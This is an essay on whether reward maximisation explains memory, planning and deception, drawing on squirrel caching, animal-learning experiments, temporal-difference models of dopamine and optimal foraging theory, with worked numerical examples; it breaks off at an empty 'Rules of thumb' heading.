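# Whether simple reward maximisation can yield memory, planning and deception in animals and agents

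## The question and the terms it needs

Grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time, each in its own shallow hole, and dig them up days or months later. Biologists call hiding food for later use caching. The squirrel has to store food before it needs any, and later find each nut under ground that looks much like the ground around it. It also has to limit pilfering, the theft of cached food by other animals, since its neighbours often bury nuts in the same patches and will dig up what they find. Michael Steele, a biologist at Wilkes University, once sent students to recover seeds that they had just watched squirrels bury, and the students could not find some of them. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Baffling the Bandits*, this was because a squirrel would sometimes dig a hole and vigorously fill it in while still holding the nut in its teeth. It might do this several times before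 a real burial.

An onlooker would naturally say that such a squirrel remembers, plans and deceives. Some AI researchers think that maximising a single simple quantity can explain all three abilities. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a squirrel as its example and proposes relief from hunger as the quantity. Whether these researchers are right about animals and about artificial agents trained on reward depends a good deal on what "maximising reward" means.

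The answer also depends on what reward could contribute to each ability, which seems to differ considerably. Relief from hunger can make remembering worthwhile and confirm a correct dig, but it carries no information about where the nut is. That information has to come from what the squirrel perceived during the burial, and something in the squirrel has to retain it. Storing ahead of need is difficult to learn because the food comes long after the act, so a learner needs some way to credit the act for the later reward. Misleading thieves is even harder to learn from reward. When a trick succeeds, the squirrel finds the nut where it left it, just as it would have if no thief had been about. Reward could still reinforce the trick over many burials, but the signal would be weak.

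### Reward, return and value

Reward is a single number, or its biological counterpart, that tells a learner how good the present moment is. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error to act so that total reward over time is as large as possible. The learner, animal or program, is the agent, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it perceives and remembers. The computer scientist Andrew Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as adjusting its policy with experience to increase its return, meaning the reward that accumulates after a given moment. Researchers most often work with the discounted return:

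G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as the next one.

Suppose a nearly full squirrel holds one nut. Eating it now brings a small reward of 1. Burying it takes some effort (a reward of −0.5), then nothing happens for a step, and then the squirrel, now hungry, digs it up for a reward of 3. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is standard.

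| Choice | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | G when γ = 0.9 | G when γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat now | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bury, wait, dig up | −0.5 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.93 | −0.5 + 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 |

Given the same nut and the same weather, a far-sighted squirrel, with a γ above about 0.71, does better to bury the nut, while a more short-sighted one does better to eat it.

Value is the return an agent can expect from a given situation onwards if it follows a given policy. Unlike reward, it takes later rewards into account. In the example with γ = 0.9, the situation just before digging has a value of 3. The situation one step earlier has a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, although no food arrives in that step. Burying then has a value of −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 1.93, as before. So an act that takes effort and yields no food can have a higher value than a meal. Long before RL, psychologists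 had the related idea of conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral stimulus that precedes reward becomes rewarding itself.

Real caching is hard for this scheme to explain, partly because the reward comes so late. If a step is a day and γ is 0.9, a reward 100 days away counts for less than 0.003 per cent of its size; at 0.99, it counts for about 37 per cent. A squirrel that maximised discounted hunger relief would need a γ very close to 1 to bury anything for the winter. Squirrels also do not cache until they are full. In *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, Jacobs and Liman (1991) had to let each captive squirrel eat 10 to 15 shelled hazelnuts before it would cache. Burying therefore starts when hunger is at its lowest, so either the credit for it travels back from a much later meal, or something other than hunger relief drives it.

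An agent can learn to make good choices in two ways. Model-free learning adjusts the value of actions directly from their outcomes, without predicting what will happen next. A model-free squirrel whose buried nuts had often fed it would bury more readily, without needing any representation of winter. Model-based learning learns what follows from each action and uses those predictions to choose. The two lead to different behaviour when the world changes. Suppose a squirrel sees a flood cover its usual burying ground and knows that water spoils nuts. A model-based squirrel can bury elsewhere that same day, while a model-free squirrel keeps burying there until it has dug up enough spoiled nuts to lower the value of doing so. Psychologists more often use the term associative learning, which means learning links between stimuli, responses and outcomes, and covers a family of mostly model-free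 processes.

Partial observability means that an animal or agent cannot currently perceive everything relevant to its choice, so memory helps. For example, a grey squirrel standing on smooth soil cannot see where nuts are buried, although its sense of smell partly makes up for this.

### Three meanings of "maximising reward"

"Squirrels maximise reward" can mean any of three things. The learning claim is that an individual squirrel acquires an ability such as caching during its lifetime, because rewards strengthened the behaviour that led to them. The selection claim is that squirrels that cached well left more offspring, so natural selection built the ability, or the machinery for learning it. Selection acts on fitness, an animal's reproductive success, which no squirrel receives as a signal. The descriptive claim is that the squirrel behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, and it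 leaves open how the squirrel came to do so.

Biologists draw a related distinction between proximate causes of behaviour (its mechanism and its development in the individual) and ultimate causes (its evolutionary history and function). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* illustrates the difficulty of telling them apart with crows that drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. The crows may have learned that cars work as nutcrackers, or dropping nuts from a height may have evolved over many generations, perhaps before cars existed. Seeing a crow eat a cracked nut is consistent with both explanations. An experimenter can begin to distinguish them by checking whether crows drop more nuts when a car is approaching, while holding the season, time of day and distance to nut trees constant.

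The same care is necessary with squirrels. If a biologist finds that squirrels which bury more nuts raise more young, and the difference is heritable, this supports the selection claim. It doesn't support the learning claim, because the squirrels could equally well have inherited their habits or acquired them through practice. If a young squirrel hides its nuts better after losing several to thieves, that is some evidence of learning, but it doesn't show whether caching ever raised its ancestors' reproductive success. A formula that balances travelling effort against theft might predict how far apart squirrels place their nuts. It would describe the spacing well whether the squirrels had inherited it or learned it.

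Jacobs and Liman's study illustrates how much such evidence can establish. Their eight squirrels were hand-raised, and the youngest was seven months old in a study that ran from October to December, so it had presumably never lived through a winter. It still cached nuts, and it cannot have learned to do so from earlier winters in which buried nuts had kept it fed, which counts against one version of the learning claim. It could still have learned from quicker rewards, because the squirrels also hid nuts and hamster chow in their home cages and may have eaten some of it later. An inherited tendency to bury food seems more likely, but demonstrating this would require squirrels that had never recovered a hidden item.

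The learning and selection claims are compatible, and probably both hold for different parts of the same behaviour. A squirrel might inherit the urge to bury food, learn which places are safe, and remember each site using a brain that selection shaped for that purpose. Whether reward explains "caching" is therefore too coarse a question, and we have to ask it about each part separately.

The descriptive claim is too easy to satisfy. For any behaviour, one can define a reward that equals 1 when the animal does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, and the animal then maximises that reward perfectly. Silver and colleagues accept this point but make a much stronger claim, that abilities arise as by-products of maximising a reward that nobody chose in order to produce them. The description is informative only if someone fixes the reward beforehand and derives from it a prediction that could fail.

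Artificial agents raise the same ambiguity. In most RL, the agent updates its policy as it acts, using the rewards from single actions. Some programmers instead run many fixed policies, keep those that collected the most reward, and vary them to make the next generation. Later generations become skilled even though no agent needs to learn during its own lifetime.

### Tests for memory, planning and deception

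An ability needs a test that sceptics and enthusiasts can both apply, ideally to animals and programs alike. An agent shows memory when information from the past that is absent from the present scene changes its choice. In practice, this means that two agents facing the same scene choose differently because their histories differ.

In Jacobs and Liman's experiment, each squirrel cached about ten hazelnuts in an outdoor arena of 4.6 by 9.8 metres. The experimenters then removed the nuts and smoothed over the holes. After 2, 4 or 12 days they put fresh nuts that no squirrel had handled into the squirrel's own sites and into an equal number of sites that other squirrels had chosen. Smell could no longer favour the squirrel's own sites, which differed only in that it had cached there before. After two days the squirrels retrieved on average 2.7 nuts from their own sites for each nut from the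 others' sites, while the area they searched held 1.3 for each. After the longer delays the figures were 2.3 and 1.6. Jacobs and Liman counted only the nuts inside the searched area, which also ruled out the explanation that each squirrel simply liked one part of the arena and went back to it. Smell still played a part, since the squirrels regularly dug up nuts from other squirrels' sites too.

Even a slowly acquired habit would pass this test, because it also carries information from the past, so we also have to specify which information the animal kept and for how long. Episodic-like memory is a more demanding category. The animal's behaviour must show that it remembers what happened, where and when, but the term does not imply conscious recollection. A squirrel that returned to its own sites has shown that it remembers where, but not what or when.

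Ordinary speech uses "planning" for two different things. One is acting now for a later need, as a full squirrel does when it buries a nut. The other is comparing predicted futures and choosing between them, which is planning in the sense of model-based learning. An inherited urge or a model-free habit could produce the same burial, so the burial is not evidence that the squirrel compares futures. Similarly, a program can learn tic-tac-toe by adjusting the values of board positions after each game, and it will come to set traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent, even though it has no model of the opponent and does not search through sequences of future moves. A test for comparison has to change one of the possible outcomes and then observe the agent's next choice, before the agent has experienced the new outcome.

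Deception divides in a similar way. Functional deception is behaviour that misleads another to the actor's benefit, whatever the actor understands. Intentional deception is behaviour chosen because the actor represents what another will come to believe. The psychologist Robert Mitchell drew finer lines in 1986, with four levels:

- Level 1: the animal cannot do otherwise. A butterfly's false eyespots mislead predators through its appearance alone.
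- Level 2: the animal performs a programmed act when it registers another organism, as when prey feigns death.
- Level 3: the animal has learned the misleading act by trial and error. Feigning an injury to draw attention is the usual illustration.
- Level 4: the animal takes account of what the other believes, as a chimpanzee might in leading its companions away from food.

Only level 4 is intentional deception. Selection can produce levels 1 and 2 without any learning by the individual, and the claim about learning from reward predicts level 3. Level 4 could come from selection, learning or both.

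The empty holes dug by Steele's squirrels could belong to level 2, 3 or 4, or may not belong on the scale at all. The holes are known to have misled students, but to count as functional deception they would have to mislead thieves and save the squirrel nuts. Otherwise, the squirrel may just have been rejecting poor sites. To count as intentional deception, the digging would have to depend on what a rival could come to believe. A squirrel that had only learned to dig more holes when others were around would not qualify.

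Researchers who study animal behaviour commonly try to rule out associative learning before they credit an animal with anything more sophisticated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable disagreement with this practice. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that sceptics should justify making their own hypothesis the default, and others deny that the two kinds of explanation are mutually exclusive. The critics seem right at least that an experiment doesn't favour either account if both predict its result equally well. Which account is more credible then depends on independent evidence about what the animal can learn and how.

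## Learning from reward in the laboratory, 1898 to 1997

The experimental case for learning from reward began in 1898, when the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published *Animal Intelligence*, a monograph on how animals form associations. He wrote it partly out of impatience with stories about clever pets. He complained that people ignore the thousands of cats that sit yowling behind closed doors, but that a single cat that claws at a doorknob gets into all the books. Thorndike put hungry cats into wooden boxes about 20 inches long, with food in sight outside. A cat could open the door with a simple act, such as clawing at a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. Cats that escaped got the food, and cats that failed for long enough were taken out unfed.

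At first, most of Thorndike's cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach until they happened to hit the mechanism that opened the box. One young cat, number 12, took 160 seconds to escape from a box with a wire loop at the front. Its next four times were 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and in the last four of its 24 trials it took between 6 and 8 seconds. Thorndike thought that the pleasure of success gradually stamped in the impulse that had led to it, while the useless impulses died out. A cat that had worked out the mechanism would presumably have gone from slow to fast in one step. The gradual improvement is not conclusive evidence against reasoning, since in two of the easier boxes some cats came close to learning from a single success. But Thorndike also opened one box whenever the cat inside licked itself, and the cats came to lick themselves as soon as he pushed them in.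 Nothing about licking would let a cat infer that it opens a door, so the habit is hard to explain except by its result.

In a later book of the same name, Thorndike (1911) called the general principle the law of effect. If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the animal connects that response more firmly with the situation and is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. He added a law of exercise, under which repetition also strengthens a connection, and thought the two laws explained all learning, including how a child learns to talk. This is almost purely model-free learning. The food strengthens the connection between situation and response but is not part of it, so a cat can claw the loop without representing the food at all.

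Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. If our only evidence that a state satisfies a cat is that the cat learns to bring it about, the law of effect is as empty as the descriptive claim about maximising reward. An experimenter can test the law by identifying a satisfier in one situation and predicting that it will strengthen a quite different response in another. Thorndike also recognised that satisfaction and fitness do not always coincide. Overeating and drunkenness satisfy people, and many conditions that are useful to a species do not satisfy its members. An animal that learned perfectly by the law of effect would therefore promote its reproductive success only to the extent that selection had made it find suitable things satisfying.

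Thorndike added two qualifications that later became important. The first was that delay weakens learning. He expected that a cat would soon learn to turn a button if the door opened one second later, but would almost certainly never learn if it opened 500 seconds later. He also accepted that animals connect some responses with some situations more readily than others, though he found this hard to illustrate. The cats in the licking box may have been an example. Their licks dwindled to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue, and if he kept the door shut, they did not promptly try again, whereas they would have with a lever. He admitted that he did not know why.

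### Mazes without food

For several decades, most learning theorists explained behaviour through connections between stimuli and responses. According to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard that links incoming sensory signals to outgoing movements. Under a strict law of effect, a rat that finds no reward at the end of a maze would not form the right connections.

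For *The effect of the introduction of reward upon the maze performance of rats* (1929), Hugh Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with six choice points, one trial a day. One group found food at the end from the first day. The other two first found it on the third and seventh days, and before then ate only later, in their home cages. Their errors fell sharply on the run after they first found food in the maze. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik obtained the same pattern in 1930 in a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food every day, another never did, and a third first found it on day 11. According to the summary of the data in Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day.

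Psychologists call this latent learning. A single meal could have strengthened only the turns that a rat made on that day's run, including the wrong ones. Yet the next day the rats avoided blind alleys throughout the maze. Tolman concluded that they had already learned the layout and began to use it when they had a reason to. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman held that reinforcement affects performance rather than learning.

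Many textbooks overstate what the latent learning experiments show. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found two persistent errors: that the experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary for learning, and that behavioural theories cannot account for the results. Even the rats that never found food in the maze improved somewhat, so something may have rewarded them, perhaps getting out of the maze or the later meal in the home cage. A stimulus-response theorist can reply that ten days of weak reward built the right connections and that food on day 11 merely motivated the rats to act on them. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes a large part of Tolman's point, that what an animal has learned can differ from what it currently does.

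The experiments give less support to the cognitive map, the internal representation of a place that Tolman proposed in 1948. The meaning of Tolman's paper is itself disputed. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that later readers distort the paper when they treat it as his break with behaviourism. It seems fairly safe to conclude that rats can learn a good deal about a place when food plays little or no part in the learning.

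### Inherited limits on what reward can establish

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, ran a business in Arkansas that trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. They used food rewards and, by their own count, had conditioned over 6,000 animals of 38 species. But *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) also described a series of failures.

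Trainers taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. The raccoon had some trouble letting go of the coin, and when it had to deposit two, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing became worse over time, although it never brought food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and did so eagerly at first. After some weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig would need about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet, and one did not get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

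The Brelands named this pattern instinctive drift. In each case the animal had slipped into the way its species handles food. A raccoon may rub the shell off a crayfish, for example, and pigs root. The Brelands concluded that trainers could no longer assume that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, or that any response can be conditioned to any stimulus about equally easily. This is awkward for an account of behaviour as reward maximisation, because the animals had already learned the quick way to get food and then abandoned it for a slower one.

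These cases are limited evidence because the Brelands selected them from among their failures and gave few counts. Where they did give one, for chickens on a comparable task, about 80 per cent performed as intended. Learning may also have contributed to the drift. In Pavlovian conditioning, a stimulus comes to elicit a response because it has regularly preceded something important, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Pavlov's dogs salivating at a bell. The coins regularly preceded food, so the raccoon may have begun to treat them as food. This would explain why the trouble appeared only with training and why hunger intensified it in the pigs. We still need the history of each species to explain why a raccoon rubs what it treats as food while a pig roots at it.

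In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that learning is also limited by which events an animal will connect. Thirsty rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a flashing light and a noise. Some rats then received electric shocks, while X-rays or a toxin made others ill. Afterwards the experimenters tested the flavoured water and the "bright, noisy" water separately. Rats that had received shocks avoided the bright, noisy water but not the flavoured water, and rats that had been ill did the reverse. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers objecting that it used too many treatments and others too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and found that shock made rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid pellets with a particular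 taste.

Each cue worked with one punishment and failed with the other, so the result cannot be explained by rats not noticing tastes or by illness being too weak a punishment. However, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a historical account by a researcher who did much of the later work, points out that the original study lacked important controls. For example, illness might make rats wary of any distinctive taste, whether or not they had tasted it before falling ill. Later experiments added the missing controls and still found the effect. *Selective associations in one-day-old rats* (Gemberling and Domjan, 1982) found a similar selectivity in newborn pups, which makes it hard to argue that the rats had learned from earlier meals that upset stomachs follow tastes.

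Rats also learn taste aversions when the illness comes four to six hours after the taste, a delay at which experimenters have not found learning in other situations. Thorndike thought a delay of just 500 seconds would prevent a cat from learning. The delay over which an animal can connect an event with its consequences therefore varies with what it is learning, and natural selection appears to have lengthened it for a problem that matters to rats. Selection could have done something comparable for animals that store food, or given them an inherited tendency to store it, which would not require learning from a delayed reward.

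### What the rat expects from the lever

Experimenters also used taste aversion to test whether an animal represents the outcome of its action. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of whether they pressed. They then paired one of the two foods with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate much less of it. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food.

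Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever now pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill and had eaten both foods, so a general reluctance to eat or press cannot explain the difference. No rat had pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so a simple association between the lever and pressing would have been as strong as before. The rats must have remembered something like "pressing produces this food" and combined it with what they had since learned about the food. This is model-based learning, as in the example of the flooded burying ground.

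The result does not hold for all lever pressing. Adams reported in 1982 that rats given 500 rewarded presses, instead of 100, kept pressing after the experimenters had devalued the food. Psychologists call this a habit, and it fits the law of effect well. The same animal can therefore perform the same act in a model-based or a model-free way, depending on how much it has practised. The rats that pressed less after devaluation still seem to have relied on experience of reward, because a rat generally has to eat a food again before its new value affects the pressing. Foreseeing the result of one press is also much simpler than comparing several possible futures.

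### From surprise to prediction error

Pavlovian experiments raised another difficulty for the law of effect. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise preceded a shock, and then added a light to the noise. The shock now followed the light on every trial, yet the rats learned little about the light. This effect, called blocking, suggests that an important event strengthens what precedes it only when the animal did not already expect the event.

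Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a rule in 1972:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in the associative strength of one stimulus on one trial. α and β are learning rates that depend, respectively, on how noticeable the stimulus is and on the outcome. λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the stimuli present, which represents how much the animal already expects the outcome. If αβ is 0.5 and λ is 1, a single stimulus rises from 0 to 0.5 on the first trial, to 0.75 on the second and to 0.875 on the third. The steps shrink because the outcome becomes less surprising. In Kamin's experiment the noise already had a strength near 1, so λ − ΣV was close to zero and the light could gain almost no strength.

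The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single unit, so it has no place for the order of events within a trial. It also cannot explain how a stimulus becomes valuable by leading to another valuable stimulus when no food follows directly. In the 1980s Barto and another computer scientist, Richard Sutton, developed a rule that does both. It calculates an error at every step, known as the temporal-difference error:

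δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Here s is the situation the animal has just left, s' is the one it has just entered, r is any reward it received on the way, V is the learned value of a situation, and γ is the discount rate. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than V(s) implied and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where α is a learning rate. It can do this before the final outcome because it uses the value of the next situation as a provisional estimate of what is to come.

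Suppose an animal sees a cue, opens a lid and eats. All values start at 0, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and eating gives a reward of 1. The cue comes at unpredictable moments, so assume the time before it keeps a value of 0.

| Trial | δ when the cue appears | δ when the lid opens | δ on eating | V(cue) afterwards | V(open lid) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
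| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After many | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trial only the food is surprising, and only the open lid gains value. On the second trial the animal reaches an open lid that is already worth 0.5. No food arrives at that step, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the cue gains half of that. By the third trial the appearance of the cue produces an error. The value has moved back along the chain one step per trial, and eventually the food causes no error because the animal fully expects it.

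This is how conditioned reinforcement works. On the second trial the open lid does for the cue what food did for the open lid. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, gives the example of a rabbit that has often heard a clicker before being fed and will then learn new behaviours that produce nothing but the click. His own model, which he used to simulate planning experiments with apes and ravens, separates the two things that such an animal learns:

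Δv = a(u' + w' − v)

Δw = b(u' + w' − w)

In the first line, v is the strength of the tendency to respond to a stimulus with some behaviour. It moves towards the value of the next stimulus, which has an inborn part, u', and a learned part, w'. In the second line, w, the learned value of the original stimulus, moves towards the same target. a and b are learning rates. Both brackets have the form of a temporal-difference error with no discounting, and dropping the learned values from the first line gives a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule for actions. When a dog earns food for lifting its paw at the command "shake", v increases, so the dog lifts its paw more reliably. w also increases, so the command itself becomes rewarding, and the dog can learn whatever behaviour leads its owner to give the command. Lind treats the inborn values as genetically fixed, so in his model selection determines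 what is inherently rewarding, and the animal learns its behaviour from those rewards.

Conditioned reinforcement partly solves the problem of delay, because an act needs to be close in time only to the next valuable stimulus, not to the food. This works only if there is such a stimulus, and a squirrel that buries a nut and walks away encounters nothing specifically linked to that burial for weeks.

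The temporal-difference rule doesn't by itself account for latent learning or devaluation. In a maze without food, r is 0 at every step and all the values start at 0, so δ is always 0 and ten days of running change nothing. When food appears on day 11, the simplest version would raise only the value of the last place before the food. If someone spoiled the food under the lid after many trials, V(open lid) would stay at 1 until the animal had opened the lid and eaten some. To do what the rats did, a learner also needs a record of which situation follows which, whether or not reward helped it acquire that record.

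### Dopamine and the prediction error

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. Dopamine is a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, and researchers had long linked it with reward. When a monkey received fruit juice unexpectedly, the neurons fired in a brief burst. After a light had preceded the juice many times, they fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

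Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that this is the pattern of the temporal-difference error. The table shows the same shift from eating to the cue. If the food is missing after many trials, the error at that point is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the drop in firing. A rule that computer scientists had developed for machines, partly inspired by conditioning experiments, appeared to describe a signal in the brain. The match was only a correlation, but in 2013 Steinberg and colleagues supplied causal evidence by repeating the blocking experiment with rats and food. They used light to activate dopamine neurons when the fully expected food arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, as they should if the burst acts as an error signal.

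Jeong and colleagues challenged this interpretation in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). They proposed that when something important happens, an animal looks back for what regularly came before it, rather than mainly predicting forwards from cues, and that dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining in this way. In one test, mice received sugar water at random times without a cue. If dopamine signalled prediction error, the response to the sugar should have shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that setting, but it grew. They also did not find the signal moving gradually from the reward back to the cue as the mice learned. Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift in mice earlier the same year, so the two groups disagreed about the data as well as its interpretation.

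The most direct reply came from Qian and colleagues, in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They trained mice to expect a reward after an odour, then gave extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different odour preceded the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. A temporal-difference model predicted this difference if it represented the interval between trials suitably, but the backward-looking model of Jeong and colleagues did not.

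That proviso is open to criticism, because a modeller who can freely choose how to represent situations can fit many results. The backward-looking account also has supporting evidence. In experiments that Burke and colleagues first posted in 2023, mice that received rewards ten times further apart needed roughly a tenth as many trials to learn, so the total learning time stayed about the same. A rule with a fixed learning rate per trial doesn't predict this, although a modeller could presumably make the rate depend on the spacing. The question remains unsettled in 2026. Prediction error is still the standard account of brief dopamine bursts, and its defenders probably have the stronger argument about the extra rewards, but they have yet to establish how an animal divides continuous experience into the situations whose values it supposedly learns.

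## Foraging as the maximisation of food intake, 1976 to 2026

Thorndike and his successors studied how animals learn from rewards that an experimenter has arranged. Optimal foraging theory, which ecologists developed mainly from the 1960s onwards, starts instead with an assumption about what a well-adapted animal would maximise, called the currency. Theorists work out which behaviour would maximise the currency in a given habitat, then check whether real animals behave that way. In most classical models the currency is the long-run rate of energy intake, which *Rate currencies and the foraging starling* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1996) defines as the expected amount of food divided by the expected time. Time matters because an animal feeding at one source cannot use that time to feed at another. Theorists use the rate as a proxy for fitness because they assume that animals that feed faster generally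 leave more offspring.

This is a claim about selection, so it doesn't specify how much of the behaviour an individual learns. It is also an informative descriptive claim if the theorist fixes the currency in advance, though keeping to that choice can be hard. Vásquez and Kacelnik (2000), in *Foraging rate versus sociality in the starling Sturnus vulgaris*, point out that when an animal forages differently in company, it may be maximising a different currency, or the same currency with different resources available.

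### When to leave a patch

The American ecologist Eric Charnov published the theory's best-known result, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. It applies to an animal that feeds in patches, such as a bird visiting berry bushes, when eating depletes each patch and there is no food between patches. The bird will spend most of its day flying if it leaves each bush too early, or searching for the last few berries if it leaves too late.

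Suppose that all patches are alike, that g(t) is the food an animal has gathered after t minutes in a patch, and that T is the travel time between patches. Over many visits, its rate of intake is

R = g(t) / (t + T)

The best t is the one at which the derivative of R is zero. By the quotient rule, this requires g'(t)(t + T) − g(t) = 0, or

g'(t) = g(t) / (t + T) = R

The left side is the marginal rate, which is the patch's yield at that moment. The right side is the average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. The animal should therefore leave when the patch's current yield falls to the average for the habitat. Before that point, another minute in the patch raises the average, and after it, another minute lowers the average. Charnov's full version also subtracts the energy used in travelling and searching, and it allows for several kinds of patch. The animal should leave all of them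 at the same marginal rate, so it should stay longer in rich patches because their yield takes longer to fall that far.

For example, let g(t) = 10t/(t + 5). The patch holds ten items, and the forager gets the first five in five minutes. The marginal rate is 50/(t + 5)². Setting this equal to 10t/((t + 5)(t + T)) and cancelling gives t² = 5T, so the best stay is √(5T). The table compares the best stay with stays half and twice as long.

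| Travel time (min) | Stay (min) | Items per visit | Marginal rate on leaving | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5 (best) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 (best) | 6.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

At the best length of stay, the marginal rate equals the average rate, which is 0.5 items a minute for the short journey and about 0.22 for the long one. Quadrupling the travel time doubles the best stay. Experimenters usually test this kind of prediction, that animals stay longer when the journey is longer. The table also shows that an animal that stays half or twice as long as it should loses only about a tenth of its intake, so a good intake is weak evidence of good timing.

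### Starlings and their journeys

In 1984 the zoologist Alex Kacelnik trained parent starlings to collect mealworms for their chicks from a dispenser, and varied its distance from the nest. Each worm took longer to arrive than the one before, so the dispenser behaved like a patch that was running out. *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990) reports that the marginal value theorem accurately predicted how the average number of worms per visit changed with the average travel time.

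But the travel time stayed constant within each session, so a starling that remembered only its last journey would have behaved just like one that averaged over the whole session. To separate these possibilities, Cuthill and colleagues kept six wild-caught starlings in cages where a "journey" meant flying between two perches either 5 or 60 times. A computer chose the number at random before each journey. The bird could then get turkey crumbs by hopping on another perch, but each delivery took more hops than the one before. The first took one hop, the fifth came after 28 hops in total and the seventh after 106.

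The length of one journey did not predict the length of the next, so a bird that maximised its long-run rate would have ignored the last journey and gone by the average. The starlings instead took between 0.67 and 0.94 more deliveries after a long journey than after a short one, depending on which earlier journeys the researchers held constant. Those earlier journeys had no detectable effect. If the birds had taken more only because a long flight left more room in their crops, six other starlings that could get a delivery every five hops, up to a maximum of five, would also have taken more after long journeys. They usually took all five whatever the journey had been, which is the best policy under those conditions.

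Cuthill and colleagues suggest that starlings give heavy weight to their latest journey because successive journeys in the wild may resemble each other. They calculated how different policies would do under a range of conditions, and adjusting to recent journeys did better overall than averaging, although it yielded less food in particular cases. If they are right, the birds' behaviour was suboptimal in the cage because selection had suited it to a different environment. Learning also contributed, since the birds needed about three weeks of training to use the perches and feeder, but they may well have inherited the weight they gave to the latest journey.

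### Staying too long

Many species adjust in the direction that the theorem predicts. In 1977, for example, Richard Cowie found that great tits stayed longer in patches when travel between them took longer. But animals often miss the predicted length of stay, usually by staying too long. Screaming hairy armadillos and guinea pigs both did so in experiments that Cassini, Kacelnik and Segura published in 1990.

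Ignorance could account for some of this overstaying. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, note that the marginal value theorem assumes an animal already knows the average rate of food intake in its habitat and does not explain how it would find out. They calculated that even an ideal forager, if very unsure how much food a patch holds, will stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early. Uncertainty alone therefore does not predict overstaying everywhere.

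Discounting gives a more general reason for overstaying. An animal that leaves a patch gives up food now for food after a journey, so if it discounts later food, it will stay longer. In laboratory tasks that imitate foraging, people and monkeys tend to overstay, and researchers have accounted for much of the excess by allowing for discounting or sensitivity to risk. Yet people gathering mushrooms in the wild have left patches at about the time the theorem predicts without discounting. It is not clear why the same species would discount in one setting and not the other. Researchers also run some risk of circularity if they estimate the discount rate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

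### Rules of thumb

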